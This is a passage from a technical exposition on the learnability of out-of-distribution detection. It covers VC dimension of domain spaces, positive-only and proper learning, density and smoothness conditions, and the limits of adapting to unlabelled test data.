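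Garov and Chaudhuri claim to refute it with the class of detectors that accept all of $[0,1]$ except one point. This class has VC dimension 1, because a detector can reject any one point of the interval but never two. In each of their domains, the ID data is spread over $[0,1]$ outside a narrow gap, and the OOD data is at a single point in the gap. They argue that the class contains a perfect detector for each domain, but that detection is not learnable.

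The published example does not refute the conjecture, because it does not satisfy the compatibility condition. The paper's restatement of the conjecture requires only a detector that is nearly optimal on each domain separately, but compatibility requires one detector to work for all the OOD distributions that may accompany the same ID distribution. In the example, the same ID distribution occurs with an OOD point anywhere in the gap, and no detector in the class rejects more than one of these points. The conjecture therefore implies that detection is not learnable here, which is correct.

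There is also a smaller error. To simplify the proof, the construction moves the ID probability that would have fallen in the gap to the point 3. Every detector in the class rejects that point, so no detector in it is perfect on these domains.

A small change fixes both problems. Let the OOD point always be the centre of the gap, and let the ID data be uniform on the part of $[0,1]$ outside the gap, with nothing at 3. Each ID distribution then determines its OOD distribution, and the detector that rejects only the centre of the gap has zero risk. We also add a domain whose ID data is uniform on all of $[0,1]$ and whose OOD inputs are all at 2. Every detector in the class has zero risk on this domain. The compatibility condition now holds on the whole domain space, and the VC dimension is still 1.

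Detection is still not learnable. For a given sample size, a narrow enough gap makes the sample almost certain to look as if it came from the whole interval. The learner must then pick the OOD point with practically no information about it. If there are ten candidate points, its detector rejects at most one of them, so for at least one candidate the expected OOD risk is close to 0.9 or higher. With more candidates, this risk approaches 1. A larger class would not help, because these are the domains from the proof of Theorem 2 above, on which detection is not non-uniformly learnable even with every detector available.

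So Garov and Chaudhuri are right that the conjecture is false, though their example needs this repair. The other direction of the conjecture also fails. In the earlier class, each detector accepts $[0,1]$ and exactly one of the points $2+1/k$. That class also has VC dimension 1, and detection is learnable with it even though compatibility fails.

The conjecture does not account for ID distributions that are almost identical but require different detectors. Compatibility ensures that a good detector exists for each ID distribution, and finite VC dimension ensures that a sample gives reliable estimates of every detector's ID risk. In the repaired example, every detector in the class has zero ID risk on every domain, so these estimates are perfectly accurate but don't help the learner choose between detectors.

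## Which capacity decides the outcome

On the separate space, most useful classes of finite VC dimension fail, and a class of infinite VC dimension can fail too. How capacity matters depends on whether the VC dimension measures the variety of detectors the learner may return or the variety of boundaries between ID and OOD data it may face. In ordinary realizable learning, the true labels come from the same class as the learner's answer, so a small class also means few possible boundaries.

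Theorem 5 of Fang and colleagues limits only the capacity of the detectors. The separate space still allows almost every division of a finite set of points into ID and OOD, so a smaller detector class only gives the learner fewer detectors to choose from. A capacity limit can help only if it restricts the boundaries between ID and OOD that the space allows.

### The VC dimension of a domain space

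Garov and Chaudhuri define a VC dimension for domain spaces, in which the hypothesis class does not appear. A domain space shatters a finite set of points $S$ if, for every subset $A$ of $S$, it contains a domain with

$$\mathrm{supp}\,D_{in}\cap S = A \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{supp}\,D_{out}\cap S = S\setminus A.$$

The VC dimension of the domain space is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

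On the real line, the separate space has infinite dimension, because we can spread $D_{in}$ over any finite set $A$ and $D_{out}$ over any other points. On a finite input space with $m$ points, its dimension is $m-1$ rather than $m$, because at least one input has to be ID. If the designer knows that the ID data fill an interval and the OOD data lie outside it, the dimension drops to 2, as for the class of intervals.

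Infinite dimension usually prevents uniform learning, even if the learner may return any set. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this as a "no free lunch" theorem, a name theorists use for results showing that no learner does well on every problem. The theorem also assumes that if the domain space contains a domain, it contains every other domain with the same two supports, however probability is distributed within them.

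The proof extends the earlier lower bound for finite input spaces. Suppose that the learner draws $N$ samples, and take $3N$ points that the domain space shatters. Pick $2N$ of them at random to be ID. Because probability can move freely, we can spread almost all of the ID probability evenly over these points, and almost all of the OOD probability evenly over the other $N$. As before, the sample gives no clue about which of the unseen points are ID. If the learner accepts them all, its alpha-risk is $\alpha$. If it has seen $k$ different points, where $k$ is at most $N$, and rejects all the others, its alpha-risk is

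$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{2N-k}{2N} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{2}.$$

Accepting some points and rejecting others gives an average risk between $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$. On some domain, the learner's alpha-risk is therefore at least $\min\{\alpha, (1-\alpha)/2\}$, which is 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The choice of $2N$ ID points is arbitrary, and a larger number gives a stronger bound. With $M$ ID points, rejecting everything unseen has risk at least $(1-\alpha)(1-N/M)$. As $M$ grows, the bound therefore rises to $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, the same as for the invisible gap.

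The premise about moving probability matters. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and let the ID support be any set $A$ that leaves some numbers out. Each number $k$ in $A$ has an ID probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, and the OOD data are distributed over the remaining numbers in the same way. This domain space shatters every finite set, so its dimension is infinite. But a learner that accepts exactly the numbers it has seen succeeds uniformly. All but 0.1% of the ID data lie on the eleven consecutive numbers starting with the smallest member of $A$, and by the earlier bound on missing mass, 10,000 samples miss at most 0.04% of the data on those numbers on average. The expected ID risk is therefore below 0.15% whatever $A$ is, and the OOD risk is zero. The learner succeeds even though the supports are as complicated as they could be, because almost all of the complication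 is among numbers with very little probability.

Garov and Chaudhuri also give a version of the theorem for distributions with densities. Because such distributions assign zero probability to any single point, this version uses small disjoint regions instead of points.

### Why a small dimension is not enough

A finite dimension, however, does not guarantee learnability. The domains with an invisible gap form a space of dimension 1, yet no learner succeeds on them, even non-uniformly. Each domain's OOD support is a single point, and shattering two points would require a domain with both in its OOD support. The dimension is low only because the OOD supports are tiny, and it hardly reflects the ID supports.

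We could measure the VC dimension of the ID supports and the OOD supports separately. For the domains with a gap, these dimensions are 2 and 1, respectively. Garov and Chaudhuri give a second example in which both are 1 and uniform learning still fails. Its inputs are the whole numbers, the only OOD input is a number $m$, and the ID support contains all the others. For some $n \ge m$, each number from 1 to $n$ except $m$ has ID probability $1/n$, and the remaining $1/n$ is spread over the numbers above $n$.

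To find $m$, the learner has to determine which number is missing. With $n = 1{,}000$, it needs about 7,500 draws on average to see all the other numbers up to 1,000, and $n$ can be as large as we like. A learner with fewer than $n/2$ samples has a worst-case alpha-risk of at least $\min\{\alpha, (1-\alpha)/2\}$, the same bound as in the no-free-lunch theorem. With labels, one OOD example would identify $m$.

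VC dimension 1 does help if one ID support is known to be safe, meaning that no OOD distribution puts probability on it. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is then uniformly learnable if the supports are disjoint, the ID supports have VC dimension 1, and the learner can check which combinations of labels are possible for two given points. For example, let the ID support be $[0,t]$ for some unknown $t \ge 0$, with all OOD inputs above $t$. The support $\{0\}$ is safe, and the learner accepts everything from 0 up to its largest sample. Their bound is $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ samples, so 60 samples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The example with a missing number has no safe support, because any number might be the missing one.

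### When the true boundary belongs to a known class

In the example with $[0,t]$, the learner can accept inputs it has never seen because every possible ID support that contains its samples also contains those inputs. Positive-only learning turns this into a general method. The designer knows a class $\mathcal{C}$ of sets, called concepts, that includes the true ID region. The ID data come from inside this region and the OOD data from outside it, but the distributions are otherwise arbitrary.

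The closure of a sample $S$ is the intersection of all the concepts that are consistent with it:

$$\mathrm{clos}(S) = \bigcap\,\{c\in\mathcal{C} : S\subseteq c\}.$$

Every point in the closure belongs to the true concept, because the closure is the intersection of all consistent concepts, including the true one. For every point outside the closure, some consistent concept excludes it, so the point may be OOD. The closure is therefore the largest region the learner can accept with no risk of accepting an OOD input. When the concepts are intervals, the closure is the smallest interval that contains the sample.

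If the learner may return any set, learning from positive examples alone is uniformly possible if and only if the class of all finite intersections of concepts has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this classical theorem to Gereb-Graus (1989).

The learner for the "if" direction returns the closure, so its OOD risk is zero. Its ID risk is small for the ordinary reason that a set from a class of finite VC dimension is unlikely to contain a large sample and still miss much of the distribution. (The closure may be an intersection of infinitely many concepts, but on any finite set of points finitely many of them produce the same pattern, so this does not raise the VC dimension.)

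For the "only if" direction, suppose the intersections shatter a large set $T$. Then for every subset $A$ of $T$ and every point $x$ of $T$ outside $A$, some single concept contains $A$ and leaves out $x$. We choose $A$ as a random half of $T$, spread the ID data evenly over it, and put all the OOD data on a random point of the other half. The no-free-lunch calculation then applies again, and since $T$ can be as large as we like, no sample size is enough.

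Intersections matter here for the same reason the compatibility condition does. One detector has to be safe for every OOD distribution that may accompany the ID data, so the region it accepts as ID must lie inside every concept that contains those data. The intersection of these concepts may be far more complicated than any one of them.

### Four classes compared

| Class of concepts | Its VC dimension | VC dimension of its intersections | Learnable from ID data alone? |
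|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,1]$ with one point removed | 1 | Infinite | No |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | Infinite | No |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The intersection of two intervals is either an interval or empty, so taking intersections adds at most the empty set to the class. The earlier bound for the tightest interval, $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$, still applies because it relied only on positive examples. With 148 ID samples, the learner's ID risk is at most 5% with 95% confidence, and its OOD risk is zero. For rectangles, which have four sides instead of two ends, the same argument gives $\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$, or 351 samples at the same risk and confidence.

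Half-planes have a smaller VC dimension than rectangles, but their intersections include all convex polygons. Given any number of points on a circle, we can select any subset by using a straight line to cut off each unwanted point from all the others. The intersection of the resulting half-planes contains the selected points and none of the rest. Intersections of half-planes therefore shatter sets of every size.

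This allows OOD data to go undetected, as in the invisible gap. Let the ID data be uniform on a circle with a short arc removed, and let every OOD input be the midpoint of that arc. A straight line separates the two perfectly, but half-planes are not even non-uniformly learnable, because the earlier proof still works with the circle in place of $[0,1]$. Half-planes would be easy to learn from labelled examples of both classes, because a few OOD inputs would show where the line runs.

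Half-planes also give a less contrived example of a domain space whose finite dimension doesn't help. If the designer knows only that a straight line separates the ID and OOD supports, the domain space has dimension 3, but the distributions can still place probability anywhere within their supports.

The refuted conjecture of Fang and colleagues involves the class of concepts that each contain all of $[0,1]$ except one point. Intersections of these concepts can leave out any finite number of points. Although the class has a VC dimension of 1, this does not ensure that OOD detection is learnable without labelled OOD examples.

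### When the answer must come from the class

So far the learner could return any set, but a proper learner must return one of the concepts. Engineers who must use a fixed architecture face a similar restriction. Requiring a proper learner doesn't change which classes are learnable in ordinary PAC learning, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that it does when the learner sees only positive examples.

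Their simplest example, like the earlier one, has three possible inputs, 0, 1 and 2. The only concepts are $\{0,1\}$ and $\{0,2\}$. If every ID input is 0, a proper learner must also accept 1 or 2, and either may be the OOD input. A learner free to return any set accepts only 0 and makes no mistakes.

The example also refutes Garov and Chaudhuri's remark that the choice of hypothesis class doesn't affect learnability in the realizable case. They prove only that a smaller class never makes an unlearnable problem learnable. The class $\{0,1\}, \{0,2\}$ contains a perfect detector for each domain, but detection is learnable only with a larger class. The example doesn't affect their other results, because in those the learner may return any set.

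The main theorem of Ben-David and colleagues is that proper positive-only learning is possible if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and a property they call uniform exterior separability. The exterior of a sample is everything outside its closure. The property requires that, for every $\eta > 0$, there is a number $M$ such that, for every finite non-empty set $S$ that some concept contains, we can list $M$ concepts $h_1,\dots,h_M$ that all contain $S$ and satisfy

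$$\frac{1}{M}\,\big|\{i : x\in h_i\}\big| \;\le\; \eta \qquad\text{for every } x\notin\mathrm{clos}(S).$$

The length $M$ of the list may depend on $\eta$ but not on $S$. Each concept on the list may contain some exterior points, but each exterior point may belong to at most a fraction $\eta$ of the concepts.

Given such lists, the learner picks a concept at random from the list for its sample. Every OOD input is an exterior point, so the learner accepts it with probability at most $\eta$, and the learner's expected OOD risk is at most $\eta$. Its ID risk is low because the chosen concept contains the whole sample and the VC dimension is finite.

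#### A class that needs guesswork

Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with a class on the whole numbers that contains $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and all the sets $\{1,2,i\}$ with $i \ge 3$. Its VC dimension is 1. Most samples are easy for the learner, which returns $\{1\}$ if it has seen only 1s and $\{2\}$ if it has seen only 2s. If it has seen some $i \ge 3$, the true concept must be $\{1,2,i\}$.

The difficult case is a sample that contains both 1s and 2s but nothing else. Its closure, $\{1,2\}$, is not in the class, so the true concept must have a third member, but the sample gives no information about what it is. The learner can return $\{1,2,i\}$ with $i$ chosen at random from the 100 numbers between 3 and 102. It then accepts any given OOD number with probability at most 1%, so its expected OOD risk is at most 1% wherever the OOD data are. It will probably miss the true third member, but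 that number must be rare among the ID data, or it would have appeared in a large sample. In terms of the definition, the list for $\{1,2\}$ is the first $\lceil 1/\eta \rceil$ of the sets $\{1,2,3\}, \{1,2,4\}, \dots$

This class refutes a conjecture Natarajan made in 1987. He showed that proper learners that must never accept an OOD input need the closure of every sample to be in the class, and he conjectured that learners that may occasionally accept one need this too.

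A fixed rule can replace the random choice because the sample is random. Ben-David and colleagues' deterministic learner uses the number of 1s in its sample as $i$. This count is hard to predict as long as both 1 and 2 are reasonably common. If either appears at most $\sqrt{n}$ times in $n$ draws, the learner leaves it out and returns $\{1\}$ or $\{2\}$, which adds little to the ID risk.

The learner must sometimes reject an input from its own ID sample. Suppose a deterministic learner always accepted every input in its sample of size $n$, and let the input 1 have ID probability $1/n$. With probability at least $1/4$, the sample contains exactly one 1 and otherwise only 2s. The learner returns the same set $\{1,2,a\}$ for every such sample, so it fails if every OOD input is $a$. This differs from ordinary realizable learning with finite VC dimension, where any rule that fits the sample succeeds.

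For some classes, only a learner with its own source of random numbers can succeed, because the sample may contain no randomness. For example, if the concepts are the pairs $\{1,a\}$ with $a \ge 2$, the sample may consist entirely of 1s.

#### Why the condition is necessary

Suppose the ID data are uniform on any finite set $S$ that some concept contains, and the required ID risk is so low that the learner cannot miss even one point. For each exterior point $x$, some concept contains $S$ but not $x$, so all the OOD inputs may be at $x$. The samples have the same distribution for every such $x$, so a successful proper learner must almost always return a concept that contains $S$, and must rarely accept any given exterior point. The concepts it returns are spread out as the condition requires, except that they come from a probability distribution instead of a list of fixed length. Ben-David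 and colleagues use finite VC dimension to replace the distribution with such a list.

The class from the last section, whose sets contain 1, 2 and every whole number from some $a \ge 3$ upwards, does not meet the condition. Suppose that the learner has seen only 1s and 2s and chooses $a$ at random. If its choice is below 1,000 with probability 99%, it accepts the number 1,000 with probability at least 99%. Whatever distribution it uses, it almost always accepts sufficiently large numbers, and the OOD data may consist of such numbers. In the class of sets $\{1,2,i\}$, by contrast, a wrong guess affects only one number, so the learner can choose $i$ at random from many values and rarely accept any particular wrong number. A learner that may return any set avoids this problem in both classes by accepting only 1 and 2.

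### When finite VC dimension is enough again

All these failures depend on OOD data concentrated where the sample gives no information, such as at a single point or on a short arc. Theorem 9 of Fang and colleagues rules this out by assuming what they call a density-based space. Such a space has a fixed measure $\mu$, such as area on a square, and a number $b$. In every domain, an equal mixture of $D_{in}$ and $D_{out}$ must have a density with respect to $\mu$ that stays between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout the support of $\mu$. Detection is then learnable if $\mu$ is finite, the domain space is realizable, and the class has finite Natarajan dimension, which extends VC dimension to more than two labels.

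A short calculation for two labels shows how the density bounds help. Suppose the learner returns a detector that accepts its whole sample and, among such detectors, has the smallest acceptance region as measured by $\mu$. Let $h$ be this region and $c$ the acceptance region of a perfect detector.

1. Finite VC dimension ensures that, with a large enough sample, $h$ misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the ID data.

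2. The part of $c$ that $h$ misses contains no OOD data, so it holds at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the equal mixture. The density there is at least $1/b$, so this part has measure at most $b\varepsilon/2$.

3. Since $h$ is no larger than $c$, the part of $h$ outside $c$ also has measure at most $b\varepsilon/2$.

4. The density there is at most $b$, so this part holds at most $b^2\varepsilon/2$ of the mixture. The OOD risk is therefore at most $b^2\varepsilon$.

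With $b = 2$, an ID risk of 1% guarantees an OOD risk of at most 4%. With $b = 10$, the same guarantee requires an ID risk of 0.04%. The learner trains without OOD inputs, but the size of its acceptance region now limits how many of them the region can contain.

The assumption is strong. The upper bound on the density forces the OOD data to spread out. If $\mu$ is length on $[0,1]$ and $b = 2$, they must occupy at least a quarter of the interval. The lower bound forces ID and OOD data together to fill the whole support of $\mu$, which limits the theorem's use for the separate space. If the support of $\mu$ is connected, as an interval or a square is, two disjoint closed supports cannot fill it, so the density-based space and the separate space have no domain in common. For example, ID data uniform on the left half of a square and OOD data uniform on the right half satisfy the density bounds,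 but their supports share the dividing line.

#### Bounding only how concentrated the data can be

A learner that may return any set does not need the lower bound. According to Ben-David and colleagues, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2026) gives methods for learning every class of finite VC dimension from positive examples alone, under a mild smoothness condition on the unknown distribution. Smoothness here usually means that the probability of any region under the unknown distribution is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under a reference distribution.

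A simple procedure, which may not be the paper's, shows why such a bound is enough if the learner knows the reference distribution $\mu$. Suppose the OOD distribution gives every region at most $B$ times its probability under $\mu$. The learner starts by accepting the whole input space, then looks for a concept that contains the sample and would cut off at least $\varepsilon/B$ of the remaining region, as measured by $\mu$. If it finds one, it keeps only the intersection and looks again.

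The total probability under $\mu$ is 1, so the search ends after at most $B/\varepsilon$ cuts. At that point even the true concept, which contains the sample, would cut off less than $\varepsilon/B$. The part of the accepted region outside the true concept therefore has probability less than $\varepsilon/B$ under $\mu$, so the OOD risk is below $\varepsilon$. The accepted region is also an intersection of at most $B/\varepsilon$ concepts. Such intersections have finite VC dimension whenever the concept class does, so a large enough sample keeps the ID risk low.

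Half-planes failed earlier because their intersections can have any number of sides. If there is a bound on how concentrated the OOD data can be, only a limited number of those sides matter. With $B = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the learner needs at most 40 straight cuts.

A proper learner may still need the lower bound. Consider again the concepts $\{0,1\}$ and $\{0,2\}$, and let $\mu$ give each of the three inputs probability 1/3. No distribution on these inputs gives any of them more than three times its probability under $\mu$, so smoothness with $B = 3$ excludes no distributions, and still no proper learner can learn the class. The density-based space excludes the domains that cause this failure, because it requires each of the three inputs to appear in either the ID or the OOD data. If the true concept is $\{0,1\}$, then 1 must be an ID input with at least some minimum probability,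 so the learner will eventually see it and can identify the correct concept.

### What unlabelled test data can reveal

A batch of unlabeled test inputs can replace the reference distribution. Suppose the learner has a large sample from the test mixture $D_\alpha$ as well as its ID sample. Among the concepts that contain the ID sample, it returns one that accepts the fewest test inputs. The true concept accepts a share $1-\alpha$ of the test inputs, so the returned concept accepts at most about that share. If the returned concept misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the ID data, wrongly accepted OOD inputs make up at most about $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. The alpha-risk is therefore at most about $2(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, plus a sampling error that finite VC dimension keeps small for all concepts at once.

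Finite VC dimension is therefore sufficient again for half-planes and for the interval with one point removed. In the domain with an invisible gap, for example, the OOD point appears repeatedly among the test inputs. The guarantee is weaker when OOD inputs are rare, because it limits the alpha-risk and not the OOD risk. If 1% of test inputs are OOD and the learner misses 1% of the ID data, it can accept nearly all of the OOD inputs and still satisfy the bound. Ben-David and colleagues also cite work by Mansouri and Ben-David that proves lower bounds on the number of unlabelled samples this kind of learning needs.

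In practice, detectors that learn from test data often give inputs their own ID or OOD labels, store the inputs that look most clearly ID or OOD, and compare later inputs with them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this approach in 96 settings with image, text and document data. When at most 10% of the test inputs were OOD and they arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the examples that one such detector stored as OOD were actually ID. Its AUC was on average 0.163 lower than without updates, and 0.114 lower in a replication with new random seeds.

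The calculation with half-planes also assumes that ID data look the same in testing as in training. Balachandran found that they often differ. Detectors set using training data to reject 10% of ID inputs rejected 19.4% in testing. A learner could try to correct for this drift using unlabelled test inputs, but it may be unable to tell drift from OOD data.

Balachandran proves this by comparing two worlds. In one, the ID distribution is unchanged, but a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs are OOD and distributed exactly like the most unusual ID inputs, the "tail". In the other, there are no OOD inputs, but the ID distribution has drifted so that its tail is heavier. The unlabelled test inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so a detector that adapts to them behaves the same way in both.

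Suppose that the detector must keep its ID risk at or below $q$ even if the data have drifted, and let the tail contain a share $q$ of the original ID data. In the world with drift, every input is ID, so the detector can reject at most a share $q$ of all inputs. This limit then holds in the other world too. If the detector catches a share $\kappa$ of the OOD inputs there, it also rejects a share $\kappa$ of the ID tail, because the two have the same distribution. Hence

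$$\alpha\kappa + (1-\alpha)\,q\,\kappa \;\le\; q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa \;\le\; \frac{q}{\alpha + q(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the detector can catch at most 69% of OOD inputs when they make up 5% of all inputs, and at most 18% when they make up 50%. Balachandran's own label-free method for adjusting the threshold retained a median of 67% of the detections made by a detector with the correct threshold. This is close to the 69% limit, but that limit is for the worst case, and a detector may catch more on ordinary test data.

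The OOD inputs in this construction overlap with the ID data, but the problem remains with disjoint supports if the ID data can drift into new regions. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs lie in a region far from all the training data. They may be OOD, or they may be ID inputs of a new kind. If they are ID, a detector that must keep its ID risk at or below $q$ can reject at most a share $q/\alpha$ of them. The detector cannot tell the two cases apart, so it also catches at most that share if they are OOD. With $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it misses at least 80% of the OOD inputs, even though they are far from the ID data.

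## Geometric and smoothness conditions that make detection learnable

Without a small class of boundaries or unlabelled test data, detection can still be learnable under assumptions about where ID and OOD data lie or how their densities vary. Garov and Chaudhuri study several such assumptions, each in addition to disjoint supports. They let the learner return any set, so the capacity of the hypothesis class is not an obstacle.

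### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

Their starting point is a general procedure. Given a sample $S$, it considers every domain in the domain space that could have produced $S$, and accepts a point only if it lies outside the OOD support of all of them:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D\,:\,S\subseteq \mathrm{supp}\,D_{in}} \big(\mathcal{X}\setminus \mathrm{supp}\,D_{out}\big).$$

The true domain fits the sample with probability 1, because ID samples almost surely lie in the ID support. The accepted region therefore contains no point of the true OOD support, so the OOD risk is zero at every sample size. No larger region is guaranteed to avoid the true OOD support, because every rejected point lies in the OOD support of some domain that fits the sample.

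The difficulty is keeping the ID risk low. On the full separate space, all the OOD data could lie at any point outside the sample, so the procedure accepts only the sample itself. On continuous inputs, it therefore rejects almost all new points, including ID ones. An extra assumption helps if it excludes enough domains for the accepted region to extend beyond the observed points.

The closure that Ben-David and colleagues use for positive-only learning is similar to $\mathcal{B}(S)$. It contains the points that belong to every possible ID region, whereas $\mathcal{B}(S)$ contains the points that belong to no possible OOD support. The two can differ when there is empty space between ID and OOD data. Accepting points in that space as ID causes no errors because no data falls there, and the next condition depends on accepting them.

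If a single sample size makes the ID risk small on every domain, the procedure gives a uniform learner. If the ID risk tends to zero on each domain but no single sample size works for all of them, the procedure gives a non-uniform learner, which stops once its region passes a test on fresh ID data. For example, if the region accepts 459 fresh ID inputs in a row, its ID risk is below 1% with 99% confidence.

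### A known minimum distance

Suppose the designer knows a number $\tau > 0$ such that, in every domain,

$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathrm{supp}\,D_{in},\ \mathrm{supp}\,D_{out}) > \tau.$$

Researchers call detection under this condition far-OOD detection. No OOD input can lie within $\tau$ of an ID sample, so the learner can accept every point in the ball of radius $\tau$ around each sample. If the domain space contains every domain with such a gap, the union of these balls is exactly the region $\mathcal{B}(S)$, because any point outside them could be the only OOD input in some domain.

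This is the Devroye–Wise rule with the radius fixed at $\tau$, so the OOD risk is zero from the first sample instead of only tending to zero.

The cell argument used for shrinking balls also bounds the ID risk here. If the ID data occupy $M$ cells of diameter at most $\tau$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_{in} \le \frac{M}{en}.$$

If the designer also knows a bound $R$ on the diameter of the ID support, then a single bound on $M$ holds for every domain, and detection is uniformly learnable. The designer does not need to know where the ID support is, because all of it lies within $R$ of the first sample.

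Without a bound on the diameter, detection is only non-uniformly learnable. A large enough ball contains nearly all of the ID data, and the learner eventually fills the cells in it, so the ID risk tends to zero on each domain. But no single sample size works for all domains. There can be any number of points spaced $2\tau$ apart, and they can be divided between ID and OOD in any way, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies. With a known gap, continuous inputs therefore behave like whole numbers, or like a finite input space if the diameter is also bounded.

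Fang and colleagues had already stated a uniform result of this kind. Their Theorem 7 covers finite input spaces, and they remark that for far-OOD detection it also holds on compact spaces (in Euclidean space, those that are closed and bounded). With several ID classes, they also require that the classifier for those classes be learnable from labelled ID data. They don't prove the remark, but the cell argument proves it for one ID class. Garov and Chaudhuri's version is slightly more general because it requires only the ID support to be bounded, and the OOD data may lie anywhere.

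Fang and colleagues also state that a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent on compact spaces with a gap. The detector accepts an input if its $k$-th nearest training example is close enough. With $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$, this is the ball rule. A larger $k$ keeps the OOD risk at zero and makes the detector less sensitive to a few stray OOD inputs in the training data, but the detector then needs $k$ training examples near an input to accept it, instead of one.

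The gap also changes how much capacity a detector needs. The learner can use cells instead of balls and return the union of those that contain samples. $M$ cells have $2^M$ possible unions, which form a class of VC dimension $M$. This finite class contains a perfect detector for every domain with a gap of $\tau$ inside the region that the cells cover. Theorem 5 of Fang and colleagues does not rule this out, because it relies on domains whose ID and OOD points may be arbitrarily close.

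### What the gap costs

Let the ID data lie in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, and let $\tau = 0.1$. A cubic cell with side $s$ has diameter $s\sqrt{d}$, so its side can be at most $0.1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions this requires 15 cells along each side of the unit cube, or 225 in all. The sample sizes in the table keep the expected ID risk to 1%.

| Dimensions | Cells | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 370 |
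| 2 | 225 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 215,000 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 240 million |
| 10 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $4\times10^{16}$ |

These figures concern the average over samples. To keep the ID risk below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, Garov and Chaudhuri's argument requires every cell with probability at least $\varepsilon/M$ to receive a sample. This takes

$$n = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

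samples. (Their printed formula has $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$ inside the logarithm.) In two dimensions, with 1% risk and 99% confidence, that is about 225,000. A different count reduces it to about 16,000. If the learner fails, some set of cells with total probability above $\varepsilon$ has received no samples. There are at most $2^M$ sets of cells, and each set with that much probability stays empty with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so it is enough that $2^M e^{-\varepsilon n} \le \delta$.

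Any learner needs many samples in ten dimensions, not just the ball rule. A grid with ten points along each side of the cube, spaced $1/9$ apart, has $10^{10}$ points. All of them are more than 0.1 from one another, so any of them may be ID and any of the others OOD. By the earlier lower bound of $\tfrac12 - n/m$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, every learner with a billion samples has an alpha-risk of at least 0.4 on some domain.

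The ball rule needs far fewer samples if the ID data occupy only a small part of the cube. If they lie on a flat unit square inside the ten-dimensional cube, 225 cells cover them and 8,300 samples are enough. The rule requires no knowledge of the square, because it draws balls the same way in either case. Testing the rule on fresh ID data shows how well it performs.

### Smooth densities

A designer may be unable to name a minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a smooth density can replace it, which gives some positive results for near-OOD detection, where ID and OOD data lie close together. They call a density $f$ Hölder continuous if

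$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

for all points $x$ and $y$, with known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. The exponent $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, since a larger one would force the density to be constant. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition limits how steep the density can be.

Suppose first that the OOD density is smooth. Because the supports are disjoint, the density is zero everywhere in the ID support, so it is at most $Cr^\gamma$ within a distance $r$ of any ID point. OOD inputs may still lie arbitrarily close to ID inputs, but few do. For most of the OOD data, this has the same effect as a gap between the supports.

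The learner can again accept every cell that contains a sample, but the cells must now be small enough to keep the OOD risk low. If the cells have diameter $r$ and cover a total volume $V$, then

$$R_{out} \le C\,r^{\gamma}\,V.$$

On $[0,1]$ with $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, cells of width 0.001 keep the OOD risk to 1%. There are 1,000 cells, so about 37,000 samples keep the expected ID risk to 1% as well, compared with about 370 for a known gap of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the cells would need a width of $10^{-6}$, and the number of samples would rise to about 37 million.

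An upper bound on the OOD density would not be enough, because ID and OOD data could still occupy alternating short intervals with tiny gaps between them. Neither density would need to be much above 2, however short the intervals were. Limiting the slope of the OOD density excludes this arrangement. On an interval of width $w$ with ID data on both sides, an OOD density with slope at most $C$ can form at most a triangle of height $Cw/2$ and area $Cw^2/4$. About $1/(2w)$ such intervals fit into $[0,1]$, so together they contain at most $Cw/8$ of the OOD data, or 1.25% when $C = 10$ and $w = 0.01$.

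#### When only the ID density is smooth

If the ID density is smooth instead, the OOD data may all lie at one point $y$. The earlier proof that detection fails on the separate space used an ID density that was constant up to the edge of a gap around such a point, and the gap was too narrow to show up in a sample. A smooth density cannot drop so suddenly. With $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, it needs a distance of at least 0.1 to fall from 1 to 0. The gap may still be a billionth wide, but it now lies at the bottom of a dip at least 0.2 wide, which a sample can reveal.

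Accepting every cell that contains a sample no longer works if the cells have a fixed size. Suppose that $y$ is at the edge of a cell of width 0.001. Each ID sample may have a probability of about five in a million of falling in that cell. If any sample does, the learner mistakenly accepts $y$. The chance of this mistake grows with the number of samples and reaches 99% with a million.

Garov and Chaudhuri's learner therefore accepts only cells with many samples. A cell of diameter $r$ that touches the OOD support has ID density at most $Cr^\gamma$ throughout, so its ID probability is at most $Cr^\gamma$ times its volume. Call this limit $B$. Cells whose ID probability is below $\varepsilon/M$ contain at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the ID data between them, so the learner can afford to reject them all. As the cells become smaller, $B$ falls faster than $\varepsilon/M$. Once $\varepsilon/M$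 is at least $4B$, a threshold of $2Bn$ samples separates the cells that the learner must reject from those that it should accept. (The published proof leaves out the factor $n$.)

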